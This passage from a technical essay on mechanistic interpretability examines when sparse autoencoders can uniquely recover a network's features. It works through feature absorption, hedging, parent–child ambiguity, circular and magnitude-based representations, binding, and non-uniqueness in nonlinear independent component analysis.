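The assumption of log-linear labels already contains much of the conclusion. If the log-ratios were linear in z_1³ instead of z_1, the same argument would show that the activations are linear in z_1³ and nonlinear in z_1. In general, the layer is linear in whatever quantities make the log-ratios linear. If the label depends on the exclusive-or of two bits, that quantity is the exclusive-or, and the theorem does not imply that the layer represents the bits separately. Whether a person would recognise the relevant quantities as causes depends on the task.

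Log-linear labels also have to be uncertain, because exp(w_y · z) is never zero. If every picture determines its label with certainty, the true log-ratios are infinite, and a network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights without ever reaching an optimum. Unequal class frequencies are less of a problem because, as Zhou and Klindt note in *Complete or Sparse*, they only add a constant for each class.

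The theorems also describe exact global optima on unlimited data, and do not bound how nonlinear a layer can be when its loss is only close to the minimum. The simulations partly address this, but they involve at most 20 latents, whereas the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million columns. For recovery theorems in general, Shi and colleagues reasonably require either that the assumptions hold for the activations in question or that a further result show that violating them does little harm.

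Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap is whether a true sparse set of latents exists, and suggest that this question may be philosophical. Klindt and colleagues argue that the theory also works for features extracted from the input, as long as these features and the activations discard the same information. The labels must still be log-linear in the extracted features.

For sparse autoencoders, the most serious restriction is the choice of layer. The log-ratio argument applies to the activations fed into a linear classifier, but researchers mostly train sparse autoencoders on middle layers, as Templeton and colleagues did. Nonlinear layers follow a middle layer, so step 3 would equate the latents with a nonlinear function of that middle layer's activations. The middle layer could transform the latents by any invertible function, even a nonlinear one, without changing the network's output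 if later layers undid the transformation.

The theoretical work on language models that Lee and colleagues survey has the same restriction, because it models the next token's probability as a softmax of inner products with the last layer's activations. Yet in the experiments they review, the clearest linear features are in earlier layers. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and become less effective after that. In a study of properties including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, both methods were most effective at the 15th of 28 layers. Lee and colleagues also report that nonlinear representations were most often in the last layers. They regard this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem. For now, the evidence for linear mixing in the layers where sparse autoencoders are most common comes from experiments, and these theorems add little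 to it.

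## Features that depend on other features in the same layer

Linear mixing does not restrict how features relate to one another, so one feature may be a function of others in the same layer. For example, "French legal text" is active exactly when both "French" and "legal text" are. The equation h(x) = A z(x) can still hold exactly, with one column of A for each of the three features. But the uniqueness theorems also require data with many combinations of features, and a dependence can rule out some of those combinations.

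### The product of two features

Let z_3 = z_1 z_2, and let the directions a_1, a_2 and a_3 be linearly independent. The activations are

h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + z_1 z_2 a_3.

One could also leave out feature 3 and treat the last term as an interaction between features 1 and 2, but then the mixing would not be linear.

If z_1 and z_2 are always 0 or 1, only four activation vectors occur. The table shows how many features are active in the dictionary that generated them and in an alternative dictionary with columns a_1, a_2 and a_1 + a_2 + a_3.

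| Which of features 1 and 2 are active | Activations | Active features, generating dictionary | Active features, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | a_1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only feature 2 | a_2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | a_1 + a_2 + a_3 | 3 | 1 |

The rival dictionary is sparser than the one that generated the data. If the three nonzero vectors are equally common, the generating dictionary uses 5/3 active features on them on average, and the rival uses 1. The L1 penalty is also lower for the rival. With perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty for the last vector is 3λ in the generating dictionary and about 1.7λ in the rival.

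The rival dictionary is unique among three-column dictionaries that use one feature at a time, because the three nonzero vectors lie on different lines. Its first feature is active only on French texts that are not legal, and its second only on legal texts that are not French. It describes three mutually exclusive kinds of text, whereas the generating dictionary describes two properties and their conjunction. Both descriptions are exact, and the activations alone do not show which one later layers use.

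### When the values vary

Now let z_1 and z_2 take any positive values when active. The activations for French legal texts then lie on a curved surface. Any plane through the origin meets this surface only in a curve, so a finite dictionary needs three active features on almost all of these texts. The rival's single column no longer fits them exactly.

But the generating dictionary is still not unique. For any number t ≥ 0, replace a_3 with a_3 − t a_1 and z_1 with z_1 + t z_3. The activations stay the same because the two extra terms cancel:

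(z_1 + t z_3) a_1 + z_2 a_2 + z_3 (a_3 − t a_1) = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + z_3 a_3.

Every feature is also active on the same inputs as before. Feature 3 is active only where feature 1 is, so adding a multiple of z_3 to z_1 never activates feature 1 on a new input. Counting active features therefore cannot distinguish the dictionaries.

For example, let the three directions be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If z_1 = 2 and z_2 = 3, the code and the activations are both (2, 3, 6). With t = 0.5, the third direction becomes (−0.5, 0, 1) and the code becomes (5, 3, 6), which gives the same activations.

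Peng and colleagues state this identity for any pair of features in which one, the child, is active only when the other, the parent, is. In the product example, feature 3 is a child of both other features, so one can also subtract a multiple of a_2 from a_3. The directions a_1 and a_2 do not change if the rival dictionary keeps the same supports, because features 1 and 2 sometimes occur alone. All these dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space.

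The formula z_3 = z_1 z_2 changes with the dictionary. If z_1′ = z_1 + t z_3 is the new value of feature 1, the same relation becomes

z_3 = z_1′ z_2 / (1 + t z_2).

In the example, this is 5 × 3 / 2.5 = 6. A researcher looking for a relation between the recovered values could find a different formula for each t, so the data do not establish that feature 3 is a product.

The dependence also violates the assumption in independent component analysis that the features are mutually independent, and tests on pairs of features can miss it. For example, if z_1 and z_2 are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, their product is independent of each one separately, even though the two together determine it.

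### Missing combinations and linear dependence

A dictionary can be unique even when some of its features depend on others. Suppose z_3 equals z_1² when feature 1 is active without feature 2, z_2² when feature 2 is active without feature 1, and 0 when both are active. This is exclusive-or with varying strengths. Feature 3 is a function of the other two, but every pair of features is sometimes active together, and at most two features are active at once.

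When features 1 and 3 are active, their values (z_1, z_1²) lie on a parabola. A line through the origin meets the parabola in at most one other point, so no finite number of such lines can contain all these codes. The same holds for features 2 and 3. When features 1 and 2 are active, their values vary freely. The richness condition therefore holds for k = 2, and the dictionary, including a_3, is unique.

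Uniqueness fails in the product example because feature 3 never occurs without the other two. If some inputs activated feature 3 without feature 1, replacing z_1 with z_1 + t z_3 would activate an extra feature on those inputs.

A linear dependence does more damage. If z_3 = z_1 + z_2, then

h = z_1 (a_1 + a_3) + z_2 (a_2 + a_3).

If feature 3 is the sum of features 1 and 2, two columns are enough to reproduce all the activations. The direction a_3 can then be any vector, because adding v to a_3 and subtracting v from both a_1 and a_2 leaves the activations unchanged. If feature 3 is instead the product of features 1 and 2, it adds a third dimension. For example, the codes (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) are linearly independent, so the activations span all three dimensions.

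Ordinary categories can produce linear dependence between features. Suppose "French" and "German" are never active together and all feature values are 0 or 1. Then "French or German" is the sum of the two, and a dictionary doesn't need a separate column for it. If the strength of "French or German" varies independently of the strengths of "French" and "German", the dependence is no longer linear.

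### A recovery theorem for parents and children

Theorem 3 of Peng and colleagues shows that a learned dictionary can still recover when parents and children are active. The features come in families of one parent and two children, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". Every input activates the same number of families, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. The theorem also assumes the following:

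- When one family is active, any other given family is inactive with at least some fixed probability.
- Whichever families are active, each child in them has at least some fixed probability of being the active one.
- For each set of active features, their values vary over the whole range from 0 to 1 in every combination, with a probability density between two positive bounds.

The learned dictionary may have fewer columns than there are features. It must use no more features at a time than the true dictionary and satisfy the same length condition. Its average squared error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

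The theorem measures recovery by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a learned feature's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it is active) and equals 1 when recovery is perfect. For any target score below 1, the theorem guarantees that the parent and both children of every sufficiently common family each have a learned feature that scores above the target. If the dictionary has m columns, a family is sufficiently common when its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all families beyond the m/3 most common ones, rounding m/3 down. The constant depends on the target and the assumptions, but not on m or the total number of features.

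The proof again intersects subspaces.

1. A low error implies that, for most sets of active features, some equally large set of learned columns spans nearly the same subspace.
2. The sets that contain "pet" have only "pet" in common. The matching learned sets share a single column, which lies close to the line along the "pet" direction.
3. The sets that contain "dog" have "pet" and "dog" in common. The matching learned sets share two columns, and these span nearly the same plane as the true "pet" and "dog" directions.

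So the data determine the plane but not the direction of "dog" within it. Theorem 3 therefore guarantees that we can identify when a child feature is active, but not that we can identify its direction. For features without such a hierarchy, a companion theorem guarantees both.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about feature values. If all values were 0 or 1, "pet" would be the sum of "dog" and "cat", and the columns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" would reproduce every input with one active feature per family instead of two. The theorem doesn't cover the product example either, because feature 3 has two parents and each of them also occurs without a child.

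Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on text embeddings, in which a single vector represents a whole text. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 columns and used three labelled hierarchies (letter prefixes, places and biological species). At every level of each hierarchy, average recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 columns.

Recovery of the prefix "a" first fell and then rose as the number of columns increased. With 512 columns, the best "a" feature had a recall of at least 88% on each of the longer prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 columns, recall fell to 24% on "ab", 34% on "ap" and 39% on "as", and separate columns for these prefixes contained part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 columns, recall was at least 93% on all four, and each longer prefix also had its own feature.

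This pattern is expected if a growing dictionary has room first for the parent alone, then for parent–child mixtures, and finally for each feature separately. But the smaller autoencoders also had fewer active features at a time, and the drop disappeared when the researchers gave them as many as the largest ones. The limit on active features may therefore explain the drop better than a shortage of columns.

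### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) first described feature absorption, a failure in which a specific feature's column comes to include the direction of a more general feature, and the general feature stops activating whenever the specific one does. This corresponds to t = −1 in the replacement identity. If the values are 0 or 1, the general feature's new value z_1 − z_3 is zero whenever the specific feature is active, and the specific feature's column becomes a_3 + a_1.

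One toy model had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when active. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four were independent, a sparse autoencoder with four columns recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rare features occur only together with the common one, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The autoencoder's column for that rare feature now combined both features' directions, and the autoencoder used the common feature's column only when the rare feature was absent. It still recovered the other two features perfectly.

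They also proved that the L1 penalty rewards this. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both features are active, the parent's value is 1 − δ, and the child's column supplies the missing part of the parent's direction. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the average sum of the two values is

p_11 (2 − δ) + p_10,

where p_11 is the probability that both are active and p_10 the probability that only the parent is. In the toy model, this falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Any positive weight on the penalty therefore favours full absorption. The penalty in this proof ignores the lengths of the columns, but weighting by length, as in the loss function given earlier, does not remove the incentive. The total would still fall, to about 0.27.

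Full absorption is exact only if the child's value never exceeds the parent's, since the parent's new value would otherwise be negative. Theorem 3 rules this out by letting the values vary freely. When the parent's strength varied in a version of the toy model, absorption was partial. With both features at strength 1, the parent's learned feature had a value of 0.22 instead of 1, and that learned feature switched off when the parent's strength was 0.75.

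The child doesn't always have to occur with the parent. When Chanin and colleagues let it occur without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's learned value was 0.67 with the child present and 1.00 with it absent. Because the child rarely occurred without the parent, the reduction in penalty on the common cases could outweigh the errors on the rare ones. A uniqueness theorem for exact dictionaries doesn't rule this out, because an autoencoder minimises error plus penalty.

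### The word "short"

The same failure occurred in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. In a published autoencoder for the model's layer 3, one feature appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead.

The column for "short" had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the direction a linear probe used for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But the "short" feature's value on this token was about five times the general feature's usual value, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" feature impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the probe direction from its column, removing the feature had no significant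 effect, so the model had been using the letter information in that column.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones and those trained for the study on two other language models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. The study's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it requires the general feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to account for most of the effect. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token.

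Linear dependence may contribute to this result. If all strengths were equal, "starts with S" would be the sum of the features for the individual tokens that start with S, so a dictionary with a column for every such token could omit the general feature. Wider autoencoders have room for more of these columns. However, the parent features for letter prefixes reappeared in Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries. Those dictionaries used different models and allowed more active features, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

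*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes absorption to training that gets stuck. It shows that if one column can respond to a whole group of related concepts, such as dog breeds, some breed can split off into its own column, leaving the first column to cover the rest. It connects such patterns to partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. If so, better optimisation could reduce absorption. In the toy model above, however, absorption has the lower loss, so better optimisation would make absorption more complete. The theory also assumes that features are mutually independent, which parent and child features are not.

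Another approach is to assume more about the directions. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues consider dictionaries in which features at different levels of a hierarchy have perpendicular directions, while those at the same level need not. If a_3 is perpendicular to a_1, then a_3 − t a_1 is not, unless t is zero. The assumption therefore removes the ambiguity if the network's features do have this structure.

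Neither standard sparse autoencoders nor a variant designed for hierarchies recovered this structure from a synthetic tree of concepts. An encoder that picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next did better. The choice of encoder alone cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the replacement identity holds however the autoencoder computes its codes.

### Correlated features and the wrong settings

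Correlation is weaker than dependence, since correlated features can still occur in every combination. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder with enough columns recovered two correlated features correctly, but one with only a single column for both combined them in that column.

In the main test, an autoencoder with a single column was given two perpendicular features, the first active 25% of the time. When the second occurred only with the first, on 20% of those inputs, the column contained about a quarter as much of the second direction as of the first. Minimizing squared error alone would give a similar ratio, about 0.24, which is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. When the second feature was less likely if the first was active, the column contained a negative amount of it. When the features were positively correlated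 but could each occur alone, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing. The penalty did not help when the second feature occurred only with the first or when the two were negatively correlated.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this effect hedging and distinguish it from absorption. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrower autoencoders, while absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in wider ones. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, they added 64 columns to a trained autoencoder and continued training both the enlarged version and the original. They measured how far the old columns had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The movement was much larger for autoencoders with 4,096 columns or fewer, but still above the random level at 65,536.

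Limiting the number of active features too strictly has a similar effect, even with enough columns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. The first was positively correlated with each of the others. An autoencoder with an average of two active features recovered all five directions. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active features. Training moved it away, and the columns for the other four features each picked up part of the first feature's direction.

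A larger test used 50 features with random correlations, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder trained with its average number of active features limited to 11 recovered the features exactly. When the limit was 5, every column was a mixture, but the mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 under the same limit. When the limit was 18, some columns were mixtures but many were correct. The researchers also proved that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error.

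An exact dictionary needs at least as many active features as the true one, so if the limit on active features is too low, training has to find the best approximation, and mixing correlated features helps with this. Autoencoders that started with too low a limit also kept many incorrect features after the limit was raised to the correct value, whereas those that started with too high a limit recovered fully.

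The correct number of active features isn't known for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 columns on the small language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested the learned features on more than 100 classification tasks. The features performed best when about 200 were active on average. Below that, the columns became more similar to one another, as in the toy models with too low a limit. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100 active features. However, good classification doesn't prove that the columns are the network's own features, and for one of the layers the similarity measure barely changed over a wide range.

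### Editing one feature alone

A feature can depend on others in its layer without being caused by them. Suppose the previous layer represents two bits, and this layer represents both bits and their AND. The network can compute all three in parallel from the previous layer, without using this layer's bits to compute the AND. In the residual stream, an earlier layer may instead have computed the AND from the bits and added it to the vector.

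In both cases, the network has already computed z_3 by the time a researcher edits the activations, and an edit can only affect later computation. Changing z_1 at this layer therefore does not update z_3, even though z_3 = z_1 z_2 holds for every input.

A legal text that is not French has activations a_2. Adding a_1 to make it French gives a_1 + a_2, but real French legal texts have activations a_1 + a_2 + a_3, where a_3 represents the conjunction of French and legal. The edited vector therefore does not correspond to any input. Later layers might still handle it sensibly, for instance by computing the conjunction again, but the recorded activations don't show whether they do. To imitate a real French legal text, the researcher would have to add a_1 + a_3, or edit the earlier layer from which the network computes all three features.

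The choice of dictionary also changes what an edit does. In the numerical example with the code (2, 3, 6), setting feature 3 to zero leaves the activations (2, 3, 0). In the equivalent dictionary with t = 0.5, the same edit leaves (5, 3, 0). Both edits supposedly remove the same feature, since feature 3 is active on the same inputs in both dictionaries. Absorption has a similar effect, because deleting the feature for "short" also deletes the information that the word starts with S.

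Mixed columns also cause problems for steering. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that raising one such feature pushes the activations along several directions at once, which can produce combinations the model never encounters in training, such as a token that stands for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. If features are negatively correlated, a column can also contain the negative of a direction, which may not correspond to any concept. They suspect these problems are partly why steering with sparse autoencoders has often been disappointing.

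## Activations that are not sums of feature directions

A feature can depend on other features and still contribute a fixed direction scaled by its value. Other quantities don't contribute this way, so the mixing map itself is nonlinear in them. An angle is the simplest example.

### A circle

Suppose a layer represents the time of day as the angle θ of the hand on a 24-hour clock:

h = cos θ · a_1 + sin θ · a_2,

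where a_1 and a_2 are perpendicular vectors of length 1. As the hand goes around the clock, the activations go around a circle. They are not a linear function of θ. For example, doubling the angle from 90 to 180 degrees moves the activations from a_2 to −a_1, not to 2a_2. But they are a linear function of cos θ and sin θ, so with these as the features, a dictionary with the columns a_1 and a_2 is exact.

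The activations determine the plane of the circle but not a pair of axes within it, so these two columns are not unique. Rotating both by any angle φ gives another exact dictionary, with feature values cos(θ − φ) and sin(θ − φ). The two dictionaries are equally sparse, because in each one both features are active at all but four points of the circle. The richness condition also fails, since one feature is almost never active without the other.

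### Days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test for when several coordinates should count as one feature. They allow a feature's value to be a vector. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that meet either of these conditions:

- The groups are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
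- One group is zero on part of the distribution, and this part doesn't overlap with the rest. A feature for dog breeds with one coordinate per breed is an example.

A feature that cannot be split in this way is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. Each coordinate determines the perpendicular one up to sign, so the two are not independent. A line meets the circle in at most two points, so no sizeable part of the distribution lies on a line. Real activations rarely have exactly independent coordinates or a part that lies exactly on a line, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come to each condition.

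To find candidates, they grouped the columns of sparse autoencoders by direction and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions for days of the week, months and twentieth-century years each formed a circle in the right order. All three groups ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

The interventions used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

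For the two better models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the day or month token to a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to another day or month and replaced the rest of that token's activations with their average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with the one for the other day or month. When they also varied the distance from the centre, Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle. These results are good evidence that the models use the plane.

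Engels and colleagues regard such features as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Their version of the dictionary model is

h(x) = V_1 f_1(x) + V_2 f_2(x) + …,

where each f_i(x) is a short vector and the columns of the matrix V_i span its subspace. For the clock, f = (cos θ, sin θ), and V has the columns a_1 and a_2. Activations are still sums, but of points in subspaces instead of multiples of single directions.

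Olah's 2024 note for Anthropic, a response to this work, adds the constraint that a stronger feature must contribute a longer vector in the same direction. Under this constraint, each point on the circle belongs to a ray from the origin, and only a change of angle can change the meaning. The circles in GPT-2 fit this description fairly well, since they are cross-sections of something like a cone, in which the radius reflects the feature's intensity. One could call each ray a one-dimensional feature, but there would be infinitely many, with no reason to prefer some over others.

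Olah also thinks it plausible that any multidimensional feature is equivalent to a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. One-dimensional features can produce a circular plot if, for example, each day of the week has its own feature and the seven directions point to the corners of a regular heptagon. With one day active at a time, the activations are seven points on a circle, and the one-dimensional dictionary is exact and very sparse. The circular feature is also reducible under the strict definition, because a line through two corners contains two sevenths of the distribution.

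Continuity would favour the multidimensional view, for instance if midnight on Tuesday lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" and "very late" moved each day towards its neighbours. However, two day features that are both half active would also produce a point in between. That point would lie on the straight line between the two days, at 90% of the circle's radius, which is hard to tell from a point on the circle in a noisy plot. Engels and colleagues also found few interpretable multidimensional features, and do not know whether few exist or their method misses them.

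### Encoding by magnitude

A layer can also distinguish items by the size of their contributions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites a 2024 paper by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. On a simple copying task, these networks formed "onion-like" representations that no linear readout can access.

For example, suppose the letter A has the direction (1, 0) and B has the direction (0, 1). The first letter of a sequence contributes its direction at full length, and the second at one tenth of that length.

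| Sequence | Activations | Is the second letter A? |
|---|---|---|
| BB | (0, 1.1) | No |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | Yes |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | No |
| AA | (1.1, 0) | Yes |

The four activation vectors lie on one line, and the second letter alternates along it, so no linear probe with a threshold can give that letter. A nonlinear readout can find it by taking the larger coordinate as the first letter, subtracting 1 from that coordinate, and taking whichever coordinate is still positive as the second letter.

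If "A first" and "A second" are treated as separate features, the equation h = A z still holds, but their columns in the dictionary are parallel. Parallel columns violate the spark condition even for k = 1, so no uniqueness theorem applies. This representation also conflicts with Olah's principle that scaling a vector changes only a feature's intensity, because scaling here changes which letter position the vector represents.

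Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that a sparse autoencoder's encoder limits where its features can be active, and therefore whether it could find features like these. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate "A second" in the table. TopK features compete for sectors of different directions. SpaDE, the alternative they propose, compares activations with stored points by distance, so its features can respond to a particular magnitude. In a test on clusters in the plane, ReLU and JumpReLU features matched a cluster poorly if no straight line separated it from the others, while SpaDE matched it well.

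In the letter example, SpaDE could store one point for each sequence. This would separate the four sequences but would not show that each is formed by putting one of two letters in each of two positions. For five-letter sequences from an alphabet of 26, it would need almost 12 million points.

The one-column-at-a-time encoder from *From Flat to Hierarchical* works much like the nonlinear readout above, but it subtracts everything along the selected column. With columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would remove all of (1.1, 0) in one step and miss the second A.

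### Binding

In the binding problem described earlier, a plain sum of vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" loses which colour goes with which shape. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways a network could preserve these relations.

One is to transform each object's vector with its own matrix before adding:

h = P u + Q v,

where u is the sum of the vectors for "blue" and "triangle", and v is the sum for "red" and "square". Swapping the colours changes the activations by (P − Q) times the difference between the "red" and "blue" vectors. This is not zero unless P and Q treat that difference identically. P and Q therefore act as two slots, one for each object.

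The mixing is still linear if each feature is listed once per slot, as in "blue in slot 1" and "blue in slot 2". Wattenberg and Viégas expect a sparse autoencoder to find both versions of each feature, which they call echo features. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 40 columns instead of 20. A scene also has two possible sets of activations, because either object can take either slot.

Echo features could make steering unreliable. If a layer adds transformed information about the previous token to the current one, a probe for toxic text might pick up only the previous token's version of the feature, while the model's next word depends mostly on the current token's version. The probe would predict toxicity well, but subtracting its direction would have little effect on the next word. Wattenberg and Viégas stress that this is speculative, though they think attention layers in language models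 could easily produce echoes.

A network can also store a relation across tokens. In a middle layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, the vectors of two words together encode their distance in the sentence's grammatical tree. A dictionary fitted to one token's activations at a time might describe each vector well and still miss the relation between the two words.

### The price of pairwise features

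Another way to handle binding is to add features such as "blue triangle". More generally, if pairs of features interact through their products, adding each product as a feature makes the mixing linear again. With 1,000 features, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If 30 of the original features are active, 435 products are also nonzero, so the number of active features rises to 465.

| | Original features | With all pairs |
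|---|---|---|
| Features m | 1,000 | 500,500 |
| Active at once k | 30 | 465 |
| Share of features active | 3% | 0.09% |
| Dimensions for the spark condition | 60 | 930 |
| Dimensions for L1 minimisation, ignoring constants | 105 | about 3,250 |

A smaller proportion of the enlarged code is active, but recovery depends mainly on the absolute number of active features. If 128 features were active, as in Peng and colleagues' autoencoders, including all their pairs would bring the number of active terms to 8,256. The spark condition would then require 16,512 dimensions, but the vectors in that study had 3,072. Interactions among three features would add even more terms, since 1,000 features have about 166 million possible triples.

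Even in a wide enough layer, the uniqueness theorems would not apply directly, because each product is nonzero only when both of its factors are. This makes the product a child of both factors and brings back the ambiguity between parents and children.

Far fewer conjunction features are needed if only a few kinds of pair interact. Ten colours and ten shapes require 100 conjunctions. A scene with a blue triangle and a red square activates only two of these, which raises the number of active features from four to six. Linear mixing with conjunctions is therefore a reasonable model for binding a few attributes, but not for a layer in which most features interact.

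### Independence under nonlinear mixing

One could let the mixing map from features to activations be nonlinear and rely on statistical independence to identify the features. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that this fails without further restrictions, because if the map can be any function, infinitely many sets of independent features always explain the data. Their proof appeared in a 1999 journal article, which followed their conference paper *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998).

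For example, we can start with the earlier round cloud of two independent Gaussian features. We then rotate each point by an angle that depends on its distance r from the origin, say 90 degrees times r, instead of by one fixed angle.

1. In the original cloud, every direction from the origin is equally likely at every distance.
2. The new map rotates all points at a given distance by the same angle, so every direction remains equally likely at that distance.
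3. It does not change the distances, so the cloud has the same distribution as before.
4. The new coordinates are therefore also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

The rotated features differ from the original ones by more than order and scale, since the code (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) while (2, 0) becomes (−2, 0). A different mixing map, which first undoes the rotation and then applies the original map, produces exactly the same activations from the rotated features.

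Unlike in the linear case, the problem also affects non-Gaussian features. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe the same construction for features distributed uniformly over a square or cube, even though linear independent component analysis can identify such features. The construction rotates only the points inside a ball, by an angle that falls to zero at the ball's surface. For other distributions, *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* gives a method that transforms each feature separately to make it Gaussian, rotates the result and then reverses the transformations.

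A 1952 construction by Darmois is even more general. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains it for two activations. The construction keeps the first activation and replaces the second with its percentile among all points that have the same value of the first. Every percentile is equally likely whatever the value of the first activation, so the percentile and the first activation are independent. The construction can also start from almost any function of the two activations instead of the first activation, so almost any such function can be part of an independent pair.

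Limiting the mixing map can restore uniqueness. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if the map preserves angles locally, and the features meet mild conditions, the features are unique up to order, sign, a common scale and a shift. For the broader class of maps that keep the coordinate directions perpendicular, they prove a weaker result that rules out certain gradual changes to the map. Requiring the map only to preserve volume does not make the features unique. These theorems assume an invertible map with no more features than activations, so they do not cover superposition. Other results allow general nonlinear mixing but require extra information, such as time stamps or class labels, which a sparse autoencoder does not receive.

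### Sparse autoencoders on curved data

An autoencoder with non-negative feature values needs at least three columns to reproduce a circle, and using more lowers the L1 penalty. With n evenly spaced columns of length 1, a point halfway between two of them has an exact code whose values add up to 1/cos(180°/n). This sum is 1.41 for 4 columns, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. It can't fall below 1, so each further column lowers it by less.

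In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (smooth shapes, such as curves or surfaces), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found this pattern in training. Their autoencoders covered the circle with more and more features, each active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features.

A dictionary that uses more columns for a common manifold has fewer left for rarer features. In one theoretical model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n columns is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the share of columns that represent a new feature tends to zero as the dictionary grows. In a simulation with one manifold, otherwise ordinary features, and β far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million columns learned only about 3 million features.

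Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real autoencoders behave this way, since neither α nor β is known. When they varied the distance from the origin between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off early and the autoencoders stopped adding ever finer arcs. The cones in GPT-2 also vary in radius, so the problem may be less serious in language models than the simulation suggests.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

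- **Capture:** the same few columns span the manifold's subspace and are active all along it.
- **Shattering:** different columns cover different regions and are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping columns are active, and no small group reproduces the manifold.

The synthetic data came from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Autoencoders with 512 columns came closest to capturing the manifolds when about four features were active. They shattered the manifolds with fewer active features and diluted them with many more.

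Tests on Llama 3.1 8B covered five autoencoder designs and concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. Reconstructions of a concept kept improving as columns were added well beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupied, which indicates dilution. Many of the features for years responded to a particular last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The curves also affect the model's behaviour. Moving the activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the output probabilities smoothly.

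The columns that share a manifold may point in quite different directions. For colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the right groups by comparing how similar the columns were, but they could by looking at which features tended to be active together or to exclude each other. Engels and colleagues grouped columns by direction, which could be one reason they found so few circles.

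### Subspaces and patches

Feature directions may span a unique subspace even when the individual directions are not unique. Suppose the clock's circle occurs with feature 3 on some inputs and with feature 4 on others, and all four directions are linearly independent. The two sets of activations span different three-dimensional subspaces, which intersect exactly in the plane of the circle. The uniqueness theorems use such intersections to isolate single columns. Here the intersection isolates only the plane, because the cosine and sine do not occur separately on enough inputs to isolate each direction.

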